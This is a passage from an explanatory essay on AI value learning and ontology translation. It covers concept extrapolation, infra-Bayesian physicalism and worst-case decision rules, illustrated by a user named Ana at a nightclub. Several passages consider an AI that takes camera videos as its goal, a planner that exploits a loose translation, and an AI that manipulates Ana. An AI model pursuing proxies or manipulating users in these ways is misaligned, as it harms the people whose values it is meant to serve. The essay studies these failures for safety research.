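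The same approach works for changes of theory. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. A newer model describes atoms bouncing around, and one can translate its predictions back into pressure, volume and temperature. If they match the old predictions exactly, the new model only adds detail. If the gas contains several kinds of atom, they may not match, which shows that the old model also had errors. Sometimes a concept has more than one successor. "Temperature" now refers to a quantity in physics, but the everyday word also led to the study of how warm people feel. A value learner asked to keep Ana's flat at a comfortable temperature has to identify which of these she meant.

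Armstrong is also hopeful that an AI can learn goals about the world rather than about the camera's recordings of it. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the best-fitting hypothesis is that the goal is the videos themselves. He believes that actual happy people as the goal would fit almost as well, and much better than something unrelated such as the movements of Jupiter's moons. Ruling out the videos might therefore leave the intended goal. He has not proved this, and he thinks experiments will have to show when extrapolation succeeds. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which few people in 1776 would have predicted.

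His approach would help in the nightclub example because it would present Ana's swaying as an open question instead of assigning it a value of 0.5. Like active learning in the case of Ana's health, it depends on the AI producing the right candidates.

### Values about computations

A proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy would avoid some translations. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes an agent whose hypotheses cover both physical states and *computations*, meaning the results of running programs. Different hypotheses can use different physical ontologies, so one might describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which computations the physical world carries out under each hypothesis.

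A utility function can then refer to computations regardless of what physically carries them out. A program that sorts a list is the same program on a silicon chip or a mechanical computer, and would remain so if physicists discovered something more fundamental than quarks. If Ana's enjoyment is a computation in her brain, a goal that refers to it doesn't need a new definition whenever our theories of physics change.

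This approach suits values about minds better than values about diamonds or coral reefs. Ana's brain carries out computations at several scales, in single neurons, in whole regions and in her decisions about Friday, and someone still has to specify which of them is her enjoyment. And if dancing matters to her partly because her friends are really there, she values more than the computation in her own brain.

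The original theory also implied the *monotonicity principle*, which says that the agent can never prefer that a computation not take place. Most people would prefer that suffering not take place, so the principle fits human values badly. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops the theory without this principle.

Two other pieces of work from 2025 address when a usable translation can exist, but neither provides one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests natural latents as shared terms, while Lang and Forré require only that the AI's features be able to express the rater's.

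### What a translation must preserve

A translation can discard most of the detail in the native model, since Ana doesn't care where each of her molecules is, but it has to preserve facts that matter to her whether or not anyone observes them. A translation that depends only on what people would believe works the same way as the human simulator.

The map should also preserve consequences, which is the useful part of de Blanc's criterion. In the human-scale model, someone who is dancing can stop when she likes, reply to a friend and remember the evening. If the native model predicts none of these for an unconscious body that twitches in time to music, the map should not classify it as dancing. This test is more demanding than matching a video and would be harder for a planner to exploit.

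Sometimes the human-scale model has to change. Ana's model treats two breakfasts with grapefruit juice as the same, although her new tablets make one of them dangerous. A good translation would add that distinction to her model, since she would care about it if she knew. The translation also has to cover whole histories. Ana might end up at the same club with the same friends either because she decided for herself or because an AI manipulated her. If she values her independence, the two histories should have different scores.

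Some cases are still borderline. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A diamond maximizer with perfect knowledge of nuclear physics would still have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People could agree on every detail of a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much to care about it. Breaking a concept into parts creates cases that never came up under the old concept, and choosing a rule to classify them is partly a decision about values.

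Arbital recommends that the AI ask its programmers about such cases instead of aiming for a weighted mixture of the answers. Programmers may be the right people to ask about carbon-14, but Ana should decide whether swaying counts as dancing. Nobody has the same authority to decide about chimpanzees, so that decision would need some wider process. The AI also has to identify the people to ask. If its definition of a programmer refers to carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could leave it unable to recognize one.

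Christiano and colleagues would try to put off most of these decisions. They restricted their problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They hope that an AI that knows the plain facts about each possible future could keep people safe, keep their options open and leave the harder choices to them. Miles's argument about extending concepts suggests that even "safe" will need some interpretation in a strange enough future. But the AI would have to make far fewer borderline decisions than one that tried to work out in advance everything people value.

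The machine will still have to act while some questions are open. Averaging over the possible answers is risky, because the result depends on the scale of each utility function, and nothing fixes a common scale. A more cautious rule is to judge each plan by the translation that rates it lowest. Kosoy's agents handle uncertainty about the world in a similar way. As she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), they consider a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Under the worst-case rule, the machine at Ana's club would get no credit for keeping her at the edge of the floor, because on one reading swaying is worth no more than sitting. The rule would still not protect her if she thought swaying was worse than sitting, since neither reading allows for that.
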